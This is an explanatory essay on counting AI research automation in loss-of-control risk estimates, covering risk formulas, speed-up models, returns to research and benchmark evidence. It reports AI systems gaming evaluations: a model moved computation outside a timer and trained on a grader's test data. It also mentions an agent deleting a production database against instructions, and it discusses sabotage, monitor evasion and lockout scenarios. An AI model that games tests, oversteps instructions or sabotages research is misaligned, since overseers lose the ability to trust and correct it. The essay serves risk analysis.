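# How to count AI research automation in estimates of loss-of-control risk

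## What a loss-of-control estimate contains, and why research automation is hard to place in it

In AI risk research, loss of control means an outcome in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down AI systems that are causing severe harm. AI developers, regulators and independent researchers try to estimate how likely this is, and most of them start from what AI systems can do, such as break into computer networks, deceive the people overseeing them or help to build a weapon. AI research automation means AI systems doing some or all of the scientific and engineering work that makes AI systems more capable. It fits badly among these abilities because a better training method does no harm by itself but can bring forward every other ability that people worry about. A risk model has to include that effect somewhere, preferably only once.

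### Degrees of loss of control

There is no settled definition. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reviewed 130 works for their *Loss of Control Playbook* and found 40 scenarios that would count as loss of control under at least one of four governance documents. Only 12 were concrete enough for them to put a rough economic cost on the outcome. From these they drew three degrees:

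- *Deviation* covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience and that people can contain fairly easily. A coding agent that wiped a production database, after instructions to change nothing, falls here.
- *Bounded* loss of control covers great damage that is difficult but possible to contain, perhaps at great cost. In one scenario an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, and hospitals and ports slow to a crawl before people manage to pull the systems offline.
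- *Strict* loss of control is maximally severe and permanent. Human extinction is the main example.

The line between Deviation and Bounded is about $1.4 billion of economic loss, which Stix and colleagues adapted from a US government threshold for cyberattacks of national importance. None of the 12 scenarios fell below this line (eight were Bounded and four were Strict), so Stix and colleagues reserve the phrase "loss of control" for Bounded and Strict events. The words "severe harm" in the opening definition likewise exclude Deviation events.

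The placement is rough because they used one dollar figure for both how bad a scenario is and how hard it is to stop. Other definitions set no minimum severity. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), for example, describes a state in which a system diverges so far from its authorised constraints that the operator can no longer prevent, constrain or revert unwanted outcomes. Two analysts who both put the risk at 5% may therefore be estimating the probability of quite different events.

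### The parts of an estimate

An estimate usually takes one route to disaster at a time and asks four things about it. The first is what the system could do, and the part of a risk model that answers this is the capability term. Next comes propensity, which is how likely a system is to act harmfully when it is able to. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, organised their whole scheme for testing AI models around this pair. Then there is access. Stix and colleagues divide it into affordances, such as an internet connection or a cloud account, and permissions, which are the actions that people have authorised the system to take. Last, the safeguards have to fail: the monitoring, the security, the off switch. For a single pathway this gives

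P(pathway) = P(able) × P(acts harmfully, if able) × P(has the access, if both) × P(safeguards fail, if all three)

The product falls to zero when any factor does. For a single act by a single system that is right, because a system that cannot write a working exploit will not use one, whatever its inclinations. (It goes wrong when the able system and the badly disposed one are different systems.)

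The analyst then adds up the probabilities of the pathways. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, listed eight pathways for sabotage in its Risk Report of February 2026, including sabotage of research at other AI developers and of decisions inside major governments. Adding is a good approximation when the probabilities are small. Two independent pathways at 3% each have a combined probability of 5.9%, and adding them gives 6%. The analyst is much more likely to get the total wrong by counting the same event under two pathways.

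Published estimates use variations of this pattern. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022) multiplies the probabilities of a chain of premises about the years to 2070. One short version has three premises: advanced planning systems become possible and affordable to build, safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that people would still want to deploy, and the unsafe ones disempower humanity. The result is about 5%. Using low and high values for the premises moves it between roughly 1% and 40%, so the 5% figure is highly uncertain.

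*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) uses a separate model for each scenario. Each model multiplies how often something sets off a chain of events, the probability that the chain runs to its end, and the size of the harm. Murray, Barrett and colleagues developed the method on cyberattacks and mean it to extend to loss of control, but they do not claim that it works for diffuse risks that depend on cascading effects over time, such as disruption of the labour market. A general acceleration of AI progress looks rather like one of those risks.

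### Direct and indirect capabilities

A direct capability, such as breaking into computer systems, can itself cause or enable the harm. An indirect capability is dangerous mainly because it improves other capabilities or makes them arrive sooner, and skill at AI research is the clearest example.

The worry about automating AI research is older than the AI industry. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design still better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good called such a machine the last invention people would need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. In 2023 Shevlane and colleagues listed AI development among nine dangerous capabilities, alongside cyber-offence, deception and weapons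 acquisition. Their entry covers a model that could build new AI systems from scratch, including dangerous ones, or adapt existing models to tasks relevant to extreme risks. It also covers an assistant that makes developers of dual-use AI much more productive.

Some of their other entries are also partly indirect, such as long-horizon planning, which makes a cyberattack more dangerous. But the same system does the planning and the attacking at the same time, so a good test of the attack will also capture the planning. Research skill affects a different system, perhaps months later, so no test of harmful acts by the first system will detect those effects.

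*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) separates the risks of automating the research process from the risks of the rapid advances that may follow. The paper came out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants.

The risks of automation arise inside the laboratory. As agents take over the work, people lose track of how the next model was made. An agent with bad aims could falsify a safety experiment, plant dangerous goals in training data, or use the company's computing power for research that nobody approved. These risks fit the four-part product quite well, because they involve an identifiable system with some ability to sabotage, some propensity to do it, unusually extensive access, and a set of safeguards in its way. Consistent with this, Stix and colleagues class AI research as a high-stakes deployment context, alongside the military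 and critical infrastructure.

Rapid advances can also cause what Clymer and colleagues call adaptation lag, in which capabilities change too quickly for safety measures and governments to keep up. Another problem is proliferation, since a stolen or escaped system could keep improving outside the developer's control. The research system itself may have been obedient, closely watched and incapable of harming anyone, with the harm caused by a later system that it helped build.

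A laboratory could also automate most of its research and see only a modest speed-up, if bottlenecks such as slow experiments hold the work back. Clymer and colleagues count most research as automated once a laboratory would lose more by giving up its AI agents than by laying off half its engineers and researchers. They count acceleration as dramatic once agents can reach catastrophic capabilities quickly, for example within a year, using less than 100 times the computing power of a frontier training run and the help of only a handful of people with generic technical skills. They grant that agents may never reach this second threshold.

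### The research specialist

Suppose a system is excellent at AI research and poor at everything else. It cannot break into a network or design a pathogen, and a simple monitor would catch it if it tried. How should this system affect an estimate of loss-of-control risk?

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, provide a concrete test. They score a model as

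score = motive × capability × monitoring evasion

and build the three factors from 29 tasks. Their capability factor is the average of three parts: autonomy, cyber capability, and knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. For autonomy they test whether a model can copy itself to other machines and whether it can fix faults in real software. None of the tasks asks whether a model can make a better AI model. A pure research specialist would score close to zero on capability, and so close to zero overall. A real one would earn some points for its software skills, and probably for cyber skills that overlap with them, but it would earn them for the wrong reason.

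The score works fairly well for what Huang and colleagues set out to measure, which is the danger of the model under test. Across 13 models, it correlated at 0.84 with how often the models failed in simulated scenarios, where a failure meant completing a harmful objective and getting past a monitor. (The correlation drops to 0.57 when every model and scenario counts separately.) The specialist is harmless in that sense, but it may matter most despite having the lowest score. If it halves the wait for a system that can break into anything, it also halves the time left for protective work, meaning everything that lowers risk and takes time: safety research, security, testing, regulation and public adaptation.

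Anthropic addressed this difficulty by giving automated research its own threat model, separate from sabotage. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed that part of the February report. It agreed that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low, but it based this largely on evidence that had appeared since Opus 4.6's release. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of AI greatly accelerating research well before fully automating it. If METR is right about that, asking whether AI has taken over research is too coarse, and a risk model needs a quantity that can increase gradually.

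So the same ability appears in these works as a dangerous capability, as a deployment context and as a separate threat model, and in one scoring system it does not appear at all. A risk model can count it in three ways:

- It can enter AI research as one more capability on the list, often with a capability threshold, which is a level of ability that a developer has said in advance will call for stronger safeguards.
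- It can treat AI research as a multiplier that adds no harm of its own but makes the other capabilities arrive sooner.
- It can add a separate term for a takeoff, a period in which automated research feeds on its own results and progress becomes far faster than before.

### A worked example

A small example makes the three comparable. All its numbers are invented.

It uses a hazard rate, the chance of the bad outcome per unit of time, given that it has not happened yet. Let the hazard rate of Bounded or Strict loss of control start at 0.5% a year and double with each year's worth of normal progress, where "normal" means the pace AI would keep without AI doing research. A common yardstick for such progress is effective compute: computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If c is the number of years' worth of normal progress since the start, then

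hazard rate = 0.005 × 2^c

How fast c grows depends on the pace multiplier, m, which is how many times faster AI capabilities advance than they would without AI doing research. m is easy to confuse with productivity uplift, which is how many times more work a researcher completes with AI help. If a laboratory's staff complete twice as much work, m does not necessarily double. Whether any speed-up can sustain itself depends partly on the returns to research, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of total research effort.

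In the baseline m is 1, so c is simply the number of calendar years. The cumulative hazard over three years is the area under the curve:

0.005 × (2³ − 1) / ln 2 = 0.005 × 7 / ln 2 = 0.0505

The probability of loss of control at some point in the three years is then

1 − e^(−0.0505) = 0.049, or 4.9%

The probability is slightly below the cumulative hazard because the event can happen only once. If the hazard rate had stayed at 0.5% a year, the probability would have been 1.5%. Growth in the hazard rate accounts for the rest. The three years contribute about 0.007, 0.014 and 0.029 to the cumulative hazard, so more than half of it comes from the third year, when capabilities are highest. By the end of that year, the hazard rate is 4% a year.

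The starting 0.5% represents the product of all four terms, summed over pathways. All of the doubling comes from the capability term. Propensity, access and safeguard strength stay at their first-day levels, and no protective work during the three years lowers the hazard.

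## How automated research turns into faster capability growth

In the baseline of the worked example, the pace multiplier m is 1 because AI does none of the research. Automation raises m because AI systems complete research tasks, which helps researchers get more done and improve algorithms faster. New models are then more capable, and some of the dangerous capabilities rise with the others. Much of the gain can be lost between these steps. With the numbers used below, AI that does 70% of a laboratory's work ten times faster raises m only to about 1.4. But if AI takes over the research completely, better models also do better research, and the gain can grow from one round to the next.

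### The work that AI leaves to people

Suppose AI makes 70% of a laboratory's research work ten times faster and leaves the other 30% as it was. A project that used to take one unit of time now takes 0.3 + 0.07 = 0.37, so the laboratory works 1/0.37 = 2.7 times faster. In general, if AI speeds up a share a of the work by a factor s,

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − a) + a/s)

Even if AI did its 70% instantly, the speed-up would be only 1/0.3 = 3.3. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. The limit is 10 when AI does 90% of the work and 100 when it does 99%, so the last few per cent of automation raise the limit far more than the first 70% does.

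The 70% has to be a share of the time the work took before AI arrived. The share of code that AI writes can be much higher, since researchers also choose experiments, interpret results and read papers.

The formula also treats the parts of the work as fixed in proportion, so that plenty of one cannot make up for a shortage of another. That is probably too strict. A team with unlimited engineering help might build five versions of an idea instead of agonising over which one to build. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, allows for such trades through the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is 0 when tasks cannot replace each other at all and rises as they can. The ceiling then becomes

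(1 − a)^(−1/(1 − σ))

For a = 0.7, this gives 3.3 when σ is 0, but about 22 at Tadepalli's central value of 0.61. A laboratory would get near 22 only with practically unlimited AI labour, and σ is very uncertain (Tadepalli tries values from 0 to 0.83). Still, modest flexibility changes the result a great deal.

The 30% of work that still needs a person may also shrink. Tadepalli combines METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, with data on how long research tasks take people. On the central estimate, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the remaining work. One doubling would cut the 30% to 12% and raise the strict ceiling from 3.3 to 8.3.

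This treats length as the only thing that makes a task hard for AI. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report from a July 2025 workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), points to "messy" tasks. These have vague specifications, depend on a lot of context or have no clear test of success. Most AI tests contain few messy tasks, because clean ones are easier to grade. If the work left to people is mostly messy, the time horizon could double several times while much of that work still needs people.

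### Why a more productive researcher does not speed up AI by as much

AI progress depends on the computing power used for training as well as on research output, and faster research does not make chips arrive sooner.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives an example in which, in a normal year, computing power for training triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows 3 × 3 = 9 times. Doubling the pace means fitting two such years into one, which takes growth of 9 × 9 = 81 times. If computing power still only triples, algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient, which is three years of normal algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3) in one year. Doubling the overall pace of AI progress therefore requires software to advance at three times its normal rate, counted in doublings.

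With this even split between hardware and software, the pace multiplier is

m = (1 + q) / 2

where q is the speed of algorithmic progress relative to normal. Better AI can eventually loosen the hardware constraint too, because it earns money that pays for chips. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, include this loop in their fuller models and note that individual AI companies already benefit from it. They leave it out of their main calculation partly because it is slower than the software loop.

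Algorithmic progress does not keep pace with researchers' output either, because promising ideas need experiments, some of them large, that also use scarce computing power. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released only to selected partners, made this point in April 2026. Technical staff surveyed by the company reported an average productivity uplift "on the order of 4×" compared with having no AI help. The company estimated that this translated into an overall progress multiplier "below 2×". It thought uplift would have to be "roughly an order of magnitude larger", or about 40×, for the multiplier to reach 2×.

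The first of those estimates is easy to reproduce, but the second is not. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a reply from an AI safety research group, uses a simple formula:

speed of algorithmic research = (speed of labour)^0.55 × (experimental compute)^0.45

If everyone works four times as fast and the compute for experiments stays the same, algorithmic research goes about 2.15 times as fast. Redwood Research attributes two-thirds of AI progress to algorithms and one-third to larger training runs, so overall progress goes about 1.75 times as fast (2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3). On the same assumptions, overall progress would go twice as fast if everyone worked only 5.3 times as fast.

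The large gap between 5.3 and 40 carries over into a model of m. Some of it comes from the exponent on labour. Redwood Research considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible, and the required speed-up is about 21 with an exponent of 0.3 and about 3.7 with an exponent of 0.7. A required speed-up of 40 would imply an exponent of about 0.25. Diminishing returns may account for some of the rest, because Anthropic counts them and Redwood Research's formula describes only the immediate effect.

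But the two may simply mean different things by uplift. Redwood Research separates several meanings:

- *Serial labour acceleration* asks how much faster everyone would have to work, without AI, to be as well off as they are now. This is what the formula needs.
- *Parallel labour acceleration* asks how many times more staff, of the same quality, would be as useful as the AI. Extra people are worth less than extra speed, so the number is larger for the same benefit.
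- *Current work acceleration* asks how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI. It can be larger still, because people take on low-value tasks that they would have skipped if AI had not made them cheap.

Anthropic did not publish its survey question, so we can't tell which of these the 4× describes. If it is the last, 40× may be a reasonable figure for a doubling, but the 4× would then be weak evidence of how much research has sped up.

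These pieces can now go together. A tenfold speed-up on 70% of the work makes researchers 2.7 times as fast. With Redwood Research's exponent, algorithms then improve 2.7^0.55 = 1.7 times as fast. With the even split from Anthropic's example, m is (1 + 1.7)/2, or about 1.4. (Redwood Research's two-thirds would make it 1.5.)

### When research feeds on its own results

An m of 1.4 describes the effect of one round of AI help on a laboratory's research. The models the laboratory builds will help with the next round, and their effect may be larger or smaller than the first.

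The clearest case is full automation of AI research on a fixed stock of hardware. Eth and Davidson (2025) consider this case in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* and ask whether software progress alone could keep accelerating. Better software lets the same chips run more or better AI researchers, but the easy discoveries are made first, so each improvement takes more work than the last.

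The returns to research, r, determine which effect wins. Since r counts software doublings per doubling of all the effort spent so far, one software doubling takes 1/r doublings of that effort, and each new software doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. Meanwhile the AI workforce has doubled, because software is twice as good. Dividing the work by the workforce gives

length of next doubling = length of last doubling × 2^(1/r − 1)

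If r is 1, every doubling takes the same time and growth is exponential. If r is above 1, each doubling is shorter than the last and progress accelerates. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last and progress slows. In the table, the first doubling after full automation is assumed to take a month, a figure Eth and Davidson picked mainly for illustration.

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Second to fifth doublings, in days |
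|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 61, 122, 244, 487 |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 41, 55, 74, 100 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 30, 30, 30, 30 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 22, 15, 11, 8 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 19, 12, 8, 5 |

At r = 3, the formula gives infinitely many doublings in less than three months. That is impossible, so r must fall at some point as software approaches the physical limit of what the hardware can do. Eth and Davidson see no reason to expect this limit to be just above the level of the first fully automated researchers.

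The fading case also carries risk because early progress can be fast. With r = 0.7, software improves about 30-fold in a bit under a year before it slows down. Eth and Davidson consider that roughly comparable to a recent year of combined hardware and software progress, but here it would start from systems that can already do AI research unaided. A three-year risk estimate can therefore depend as much on how fast the first doublings come as on whether r is above 1.

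Researchers can estimate r before AI does all the research by dividing the growth rate of software by the growth rate of the human effort behind it. The research group Epoch AI did this for image recognition and got a central value of 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Eth and Davidson also cite its central estimates for other kinds of software, which range from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. They then adjust upwards because better prompting, fine-tuning and tools multiply the gains from better training, and because measures of efficiency do not fully capture new abilities. They suggest that each of these factors could double r, which brings their best guess to about 1 to 4. The adjustments are reasonable, but they are guesses, and without them the evidence supports a value much closer to 1.

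More recent work also puts r near 1. Tadepalli finds that each year AI becomes about 2.5 times cheaper to run at a fixed level of performance, while the staff of leading laboratories grows by a factor of about 2.4. That makes r about 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. The efficiency estimate is the weak part, because its four sources range from 1.1 to 3.2 times a year and cover different periods from the staffing data.

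Tadepalli adds a second condition. Greater efficiency lets a laboratory run more copies of the AI researchers it already has, but more copies help little with a task that none of them can do. Sustained acceleration therefore also requires the share of tasks left to people to shrink fast enough. On Tadepalli's central estimates, this condition holds comfortably and efficiency is the tighter constraint. But both conditions must hold, so an estimate based on r alone overstates the chance of sustained acceleration.

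Cunningham and colleagues measure the loop's present strength, while people still do much of the work in AI laboratories. They multiply the percentage responses at three steps: how much algorithms improve with more research effort, how much capabilities rise with better algorithms, and how much research effort rises with better capabilities. If the product is above 1, progress can accelerate without more people or chips. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. For the loop to sustain itself, each extra point on the index has to raise research productivity by about 15%. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by 9% since coding agents arrived.

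Doubling algorithmic efficiency currently increases research effort by roughly 50%, but it would have to double research effort to reach the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues stress that this estimate is rough, and they think the effect has been getting stronger. Below the threshold, AI still speeds up progress, but the acceleration doesn't sustain itself.

### Whether scarce compute stops the acceleration

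All these estimates of r come from years when laboratories' computing power was growing. Some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from the extra experiments they could run. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs, with the rest going to experiments. If AI multiplied the number of researchers without adding chips, the new researchers might spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

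How bad this would be depends again on an elasticity of substitution (σ), this time between research labour and compute. Suppose labour grows 100-fold and compute stays fixed. If σ is 0, research needs the two in a fixed ratio, like drivers and cars, so extra labour adds nothing once all the compute is in use. If σ is 1, as in Redwood Research's formula, research goes 100^0.55, or about 13, times as fast. Above 1, labour can replace compute almost freely.

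Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate this σ for AI laboratories and got two opposite answers. In their baseline model, labour and compute were strong substitutes. When they allowed for the rising cost of experiments at the scale of the largest models, σ was about 0. The available data on research compute and wages are thin, and Whitfill and Wu would like to run randomised trials. For now, their result mainly shows that the disagreement is about how large experiments need to be. Compute will hold back progress if it depends on experiments nearly as large as the best models, but may not if small experiments are enough.

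Eth and Davidson favour small experiments. As algorithms improve, the same experiment needs less compute, so a fixed amount of hardware can run more experiments. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from systems trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. If AI researchers were abundant, they could also find bugs before an experiment starts, stop it as soon as the result is clear, and move towards work that needs little compute, such as building better tools around a finished model.

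Eth and Davidson acknowledge a gap in the first of these replies. If informative experiments have to grow along with the best models, more efficient training does not make room for more of them. The GPT-4 example is not decisive either, since predicting how a known design will scale is probably easier than finding out which of many new designs will work best at scale. Work by Gundlach and colleagues, which Tadepalli draws on, supports this worry. They retrained older model designs with and without particular innovations and accounted for a gain in training efficiency of about 6,900 times between 2012 and 2023. Innovations whose benefit depends on scale contributed a factor of about 2,700, while scale-independent ones contributed only about 2.6. A laboratory limited to small experiments could easily have overlooked the changes that mattered most.

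Eth and Davidson lower their estimate of r to about 0.5 to 2 for fixed hardware, with the low end applying if progress needs large experiments. At 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and at 2 it takes 0.71 times as long, so progress could either slow down or speed up. Tadepalli's estimate of 1.07 does not establish which will happen, because the model behind it leaves out the compute used for experiments.

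Training time is a separate obstacle, because a new model can take months to train however quickly researchers produce ideas. Eth and Davidson answer that laboratories could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training runs. If the first run takes two months and each later run takes 90% as long as the one before, any number of runs would take less than 20 months in total. At 75%, the total would stay under eight months. Davidson's modelling suggests that retraining would multiply the time from the first fully automated researchers to strongly superhuman AI by about one to three. Any such delay would be useful for protective work, but it probably would not prevent an acceleration that would otherwise happen.

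Progress could also speed up for a while and then stall. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI is good at improving only some parts of the process. One likely example is making code run faster on chips, because the results are easy to check. But code that already runs at 50% of the maximum possible efficiency can improve only by a factor of two. After that, overall progress depends on the parts that AI has not helped with. An m measured during a spurt would therefore be too high for the years that follow.

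The participants in the CSET workshop did not agree on which of these patterns to expect. Toner and colleagues describe four:

- *Explosion:* AI automates more and more of the work, each bottleneck gives way in turn, and productivity rises 10-fold, then 100-fold, then 1,000-fold.
- *Fizzle:* automation spreads just as widely, but the discoveries become too hard to find and capabilities level off.
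- *Amdahl's law:* AI never takes over certain tasks, such as planning whole research programmes, and these set a manageable pace.
- *Expanding pie:* progress may be very fast, but it keeps creating new kinds of work that only people can do.

They found that new evidence may not resolve the dispute, because each side can interpret it to fit its view. When a model struggles to use a mouse and keyboard, someone who expects slow progress sees a limit to its general intelligence, while someone who expects fast progress sees poor software tools that a company will soon fix. When AI takes over another set of tasks, the sceptic can answer that those were the easy ones. A modeller should probably include more than one of these patterns rather than wait for data to show which is right.

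### Which capabilities rise

So far we have treated capability as a single quantity, but a loss-of-control estimate depends on particular dangerous abilities, and faster research may not improve them all equally.

Laboratories can also use better software either to provide similar abilities at a lower cost or to develop new ones. Eth and Davidson give the examples of OpenAI's move from GPT-3.5 to GPT-3.5 Turbo, which mostly lowered the cost, and its move to GPT-4, which brought new abilities. Only new abilities raise what a single system can do. Lower costs allow more copies of existing systems to run, which can also affect risk because there are more systems in use and more people have access to them.

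Where the gains do go into ability, many will spread widely. A more efficient way of training on text helps with chemistry, law and programming at once, as long as the training data cover them. Some participants in the CSET workshop thought it self-evident that a system able to automate AI research would be good at a great many other things. Others expected it to need a costly effort in each new field. Toner and colleagues trace this disagreement to a few practical questions:

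- How much special data does the skill require? An AI company has excellent records of AI research and far fewer of how a factory or a pathogen laboratory runs.
- How quickly does the system learn from a few examples? Good sample efficiency, as engineers call this, would make the shortage of data matter less.
- Does the skill depend on trial and error in the physical world? If each experiment has to wait for the result of the last one, thinking faster saves little time, unless a simulation or an automated laboratory can stand in for the real thing.

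Cunningham and colleagues build the same possibility into their model by separating narrow capabilities, which improve algorithms, from broad ones, which affect the wider economy. Only the narrow ones feed back into research, so the loop could accelerate while broad capabilities rose at roughly their old pace. They admit that this clean division is a simplification. They think a narrow acceleration would plausibly extend to other skills that are easy to check, including much of mathematics and programming, and it might later spread to the rest.

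Among dangerous capabilities, computer hacking looks most likely to get the full benefit of automated research, because it is close to programming and an attempted exploit either works or does not. Claude Mythos Preview gives some evidence that dangerous capabilities improve unevenly. Its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so very reliably in a formal version of the task. It also finished a simulated attack on a corporate network that Anthropic's testing partners thought would take an expert more than 10 hours. For known chemical and biological weapons, by contrast, Anthropic judged the new model more capable but its profile "effectively similar" for assessing overall risk.

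This example covers only one model and relies on judgements about risk, not measurements of skill. Anthropic also attributed the gains it could identify to human research, not AI assistance. Still, the example shows that a general advance can affect one pathway to disaster much more than another. Even within hacking the gains were uneven, since Mythos Preview failed a similar test built around industrial control systems.

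The pathways to loss of control that run through the AI laboratory may speed up most. The research loop rewards narrow skills such as writing code, running experiments and interpreting results, and a system would need the same skills to falsify a safety experiment or plant a flaw in its successor. Capability growth too narrow to affect the economy could therefore still raise the risk of sabotage inside the laboratory.

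A single m may therefore not fit every pathway in the worked example. If m is 1.4 for three years, a capability that gets the full benefit advances by 4.2 years' worth of normal progress, while one limited entirely by physical trials advances by 3. A pathway that needs both capabilities will usually have to wait for the slower one.

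## How large the speed-up is, and how it is measured

The multiplier of 1.4 in the earlier example came from assumed inputs. The real multiplier, m, is hard to measure because it compares the actual pace of progress with the pace if AI did no research, which nobody can observe. Researchers can observe how well AI does research tasks, how much code a laboratory produces, how much faster people think they work, and how fast test scores rise. Only the rise in test scores comes close to measuring m. The best estimate from autumn 2026 is that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI accounts for most of the increase.

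### Tests on research tasks

The time horizon that METR measures has grown quickly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay that includes internal company data, gives about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, an hour and a half for Claude Sonnet 3.7 a year later, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that. It puts the recent doubling time at about four months, down from seven months. The case for a faster trend depends on the longer record, because these three models alone would suggest a slowdown, with about four and a half doublings in the first year and three in the second. For Claude Mythos Preview, METR could give only a lower bound of 16 hours, which was near the limit of what it could measure without new tasks.

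To convert a time horizon into m, a modeller has to assume how much research each doubling of the horizon automates. Tadepalli's 60% is one such assumption, but the true share could be far lower if the work is messy.

Anthropic built its own suite of AI research tasks to rule out danger, since a model that fails at things a competent researcher does in a day is probably not transforming research. In one task, the model gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. Of the open-ended tasks that Anthropic still reported for Mythos Preview, the model missed the threshold on only one, a compiler task where it passed 77% of the harder tests and needed 90%.

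The suite is now saturated, meaning models score too high for the results to rule anything out. A pass is compatible with an m of 1.1 or an m of 3. Anthropic still publishes the scores to compare models, but no longer uses them to decide whether a model has crossed its threshold for automated research. The figure of 52 also doesn't measure a speed-up of real training, because it depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves.

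High scores also give models more chances to cheat. In the training task, Mythos Preview sometimes moved the computation into a function that the timer did not cover. In a forecasting task, it found the grader's test data and trained on it. Anthropic threw out the trials its checks flagged, and people reviewed the top scores.

Research also involves deciding what to try next, which is harder to test. Anthropic took 129 moments from real work sessions where a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction. It showed models the work up to that point and asked them to suggest a next step. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, then chose between the model's suggestion and the researcher's step. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time.

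But these moments were chosen because the researcher had done badly. On 127 other moments, where the researcher's next move had been strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The test is useful for comparing models with each other, but it gives little reason to think that Mythos Preview has better judgement than the researchers.

Claude agents have also run a whole project, on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Each team was scored on the share of a performance gap it closed. Two human researchers closed about 23% in roughly a week, while the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models. A problem like this one, where agents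 can check their score repeatedly, is close to the best case for them.

CoBench is Anthropic's attempt at a harder test. It uses problems that came up in the company's own research and that its staff eventually solved, and it asks whether a model can find the root cause. The company left out the problems that Mythos Preview already solved reliably. In its August 2026 Risk Report, as the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, recounts, the results were:

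| Model | CoBench score |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 50.3% |
| Mythos Preview | 54.8% |
| Model 2 (unreleased) | 62.8% |
| Level Anthropic expects of a model that could replace its research staff | 85% |

Model 2 is an internal model that Anthropic decided not to release. Its eight-point lead over Mythos Preview may be slightly overstated, because the filter removed problems that Mythos Preview was good at and did not do the same for Model 2. The 85% line is Anthropic's judgement, and no one has yet seen whether a model at that level could take over. CoBench consists of problems that someone noticed, thought worth solving and solved, so a model could do very well on it and still be poor at choosing a research direction.

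The tests can therefore rank models but can't show how fast research is going. METR (2026) was in a similar position when it evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 before release. It found the model substantially better than its predecessor, Fable 5.1, on tasks with checkable answers, mainly because of a strong result on a task about training a small language model quickly and cheaply. METR thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research, but was uncertain.

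### Counts of output

By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Both figures come from *When AI builds itself*. Anthropic adds that the eightfold rise is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

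The caveat could be stronger, because the amount of code can grow much faster than productivity. GitHub, where most of the world's programmers store their code, recorded about a billion code changes in 2025 and was on course for about 14 billion in 2026. Programmers surely did not become 14 times as productive in a year. Code has become easier to produce, so people produce more of it, including code they would once have decided was not worth writing.

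In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's software by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic would never have assigned someone to them for four years, so counting them as four years of saved labour would exaggerate the effect on research. The measure that Redwood Research calls "current work acceleration" has this problem.

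Output counts do help show when the change happened. Code per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024, began to rise in 2025 when Claude could run code as well as suggest it, and rose more steeply in 2026 when models began to work alone for longer. The counts also help identify the next bottleneck. Anthropic found that people could not review code as fast as Claude wrote it, as one would expect from Amdahl's law.

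### Trials and surveys

A randomised trial is the cleanest way to measure how AI affects a worker's productivity. METR ran one in early 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers and 246 tasks from projects they knew well. For each task, METR randomly chose whether the developer could use AI. The developers took 19% longer with AI, although they believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster.

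The slowdown result is now out of date because the tools have changed a lot since then. METR collected more data and concluded in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that AI was probably helping developers more than it had a year before. It had trouble estimating how much more, because some developers would not submit tasks that they might have to do without AI, and those were likely to be the tasks where AI helped most. This kind of trial gets harder to run as people come to depend on AI.

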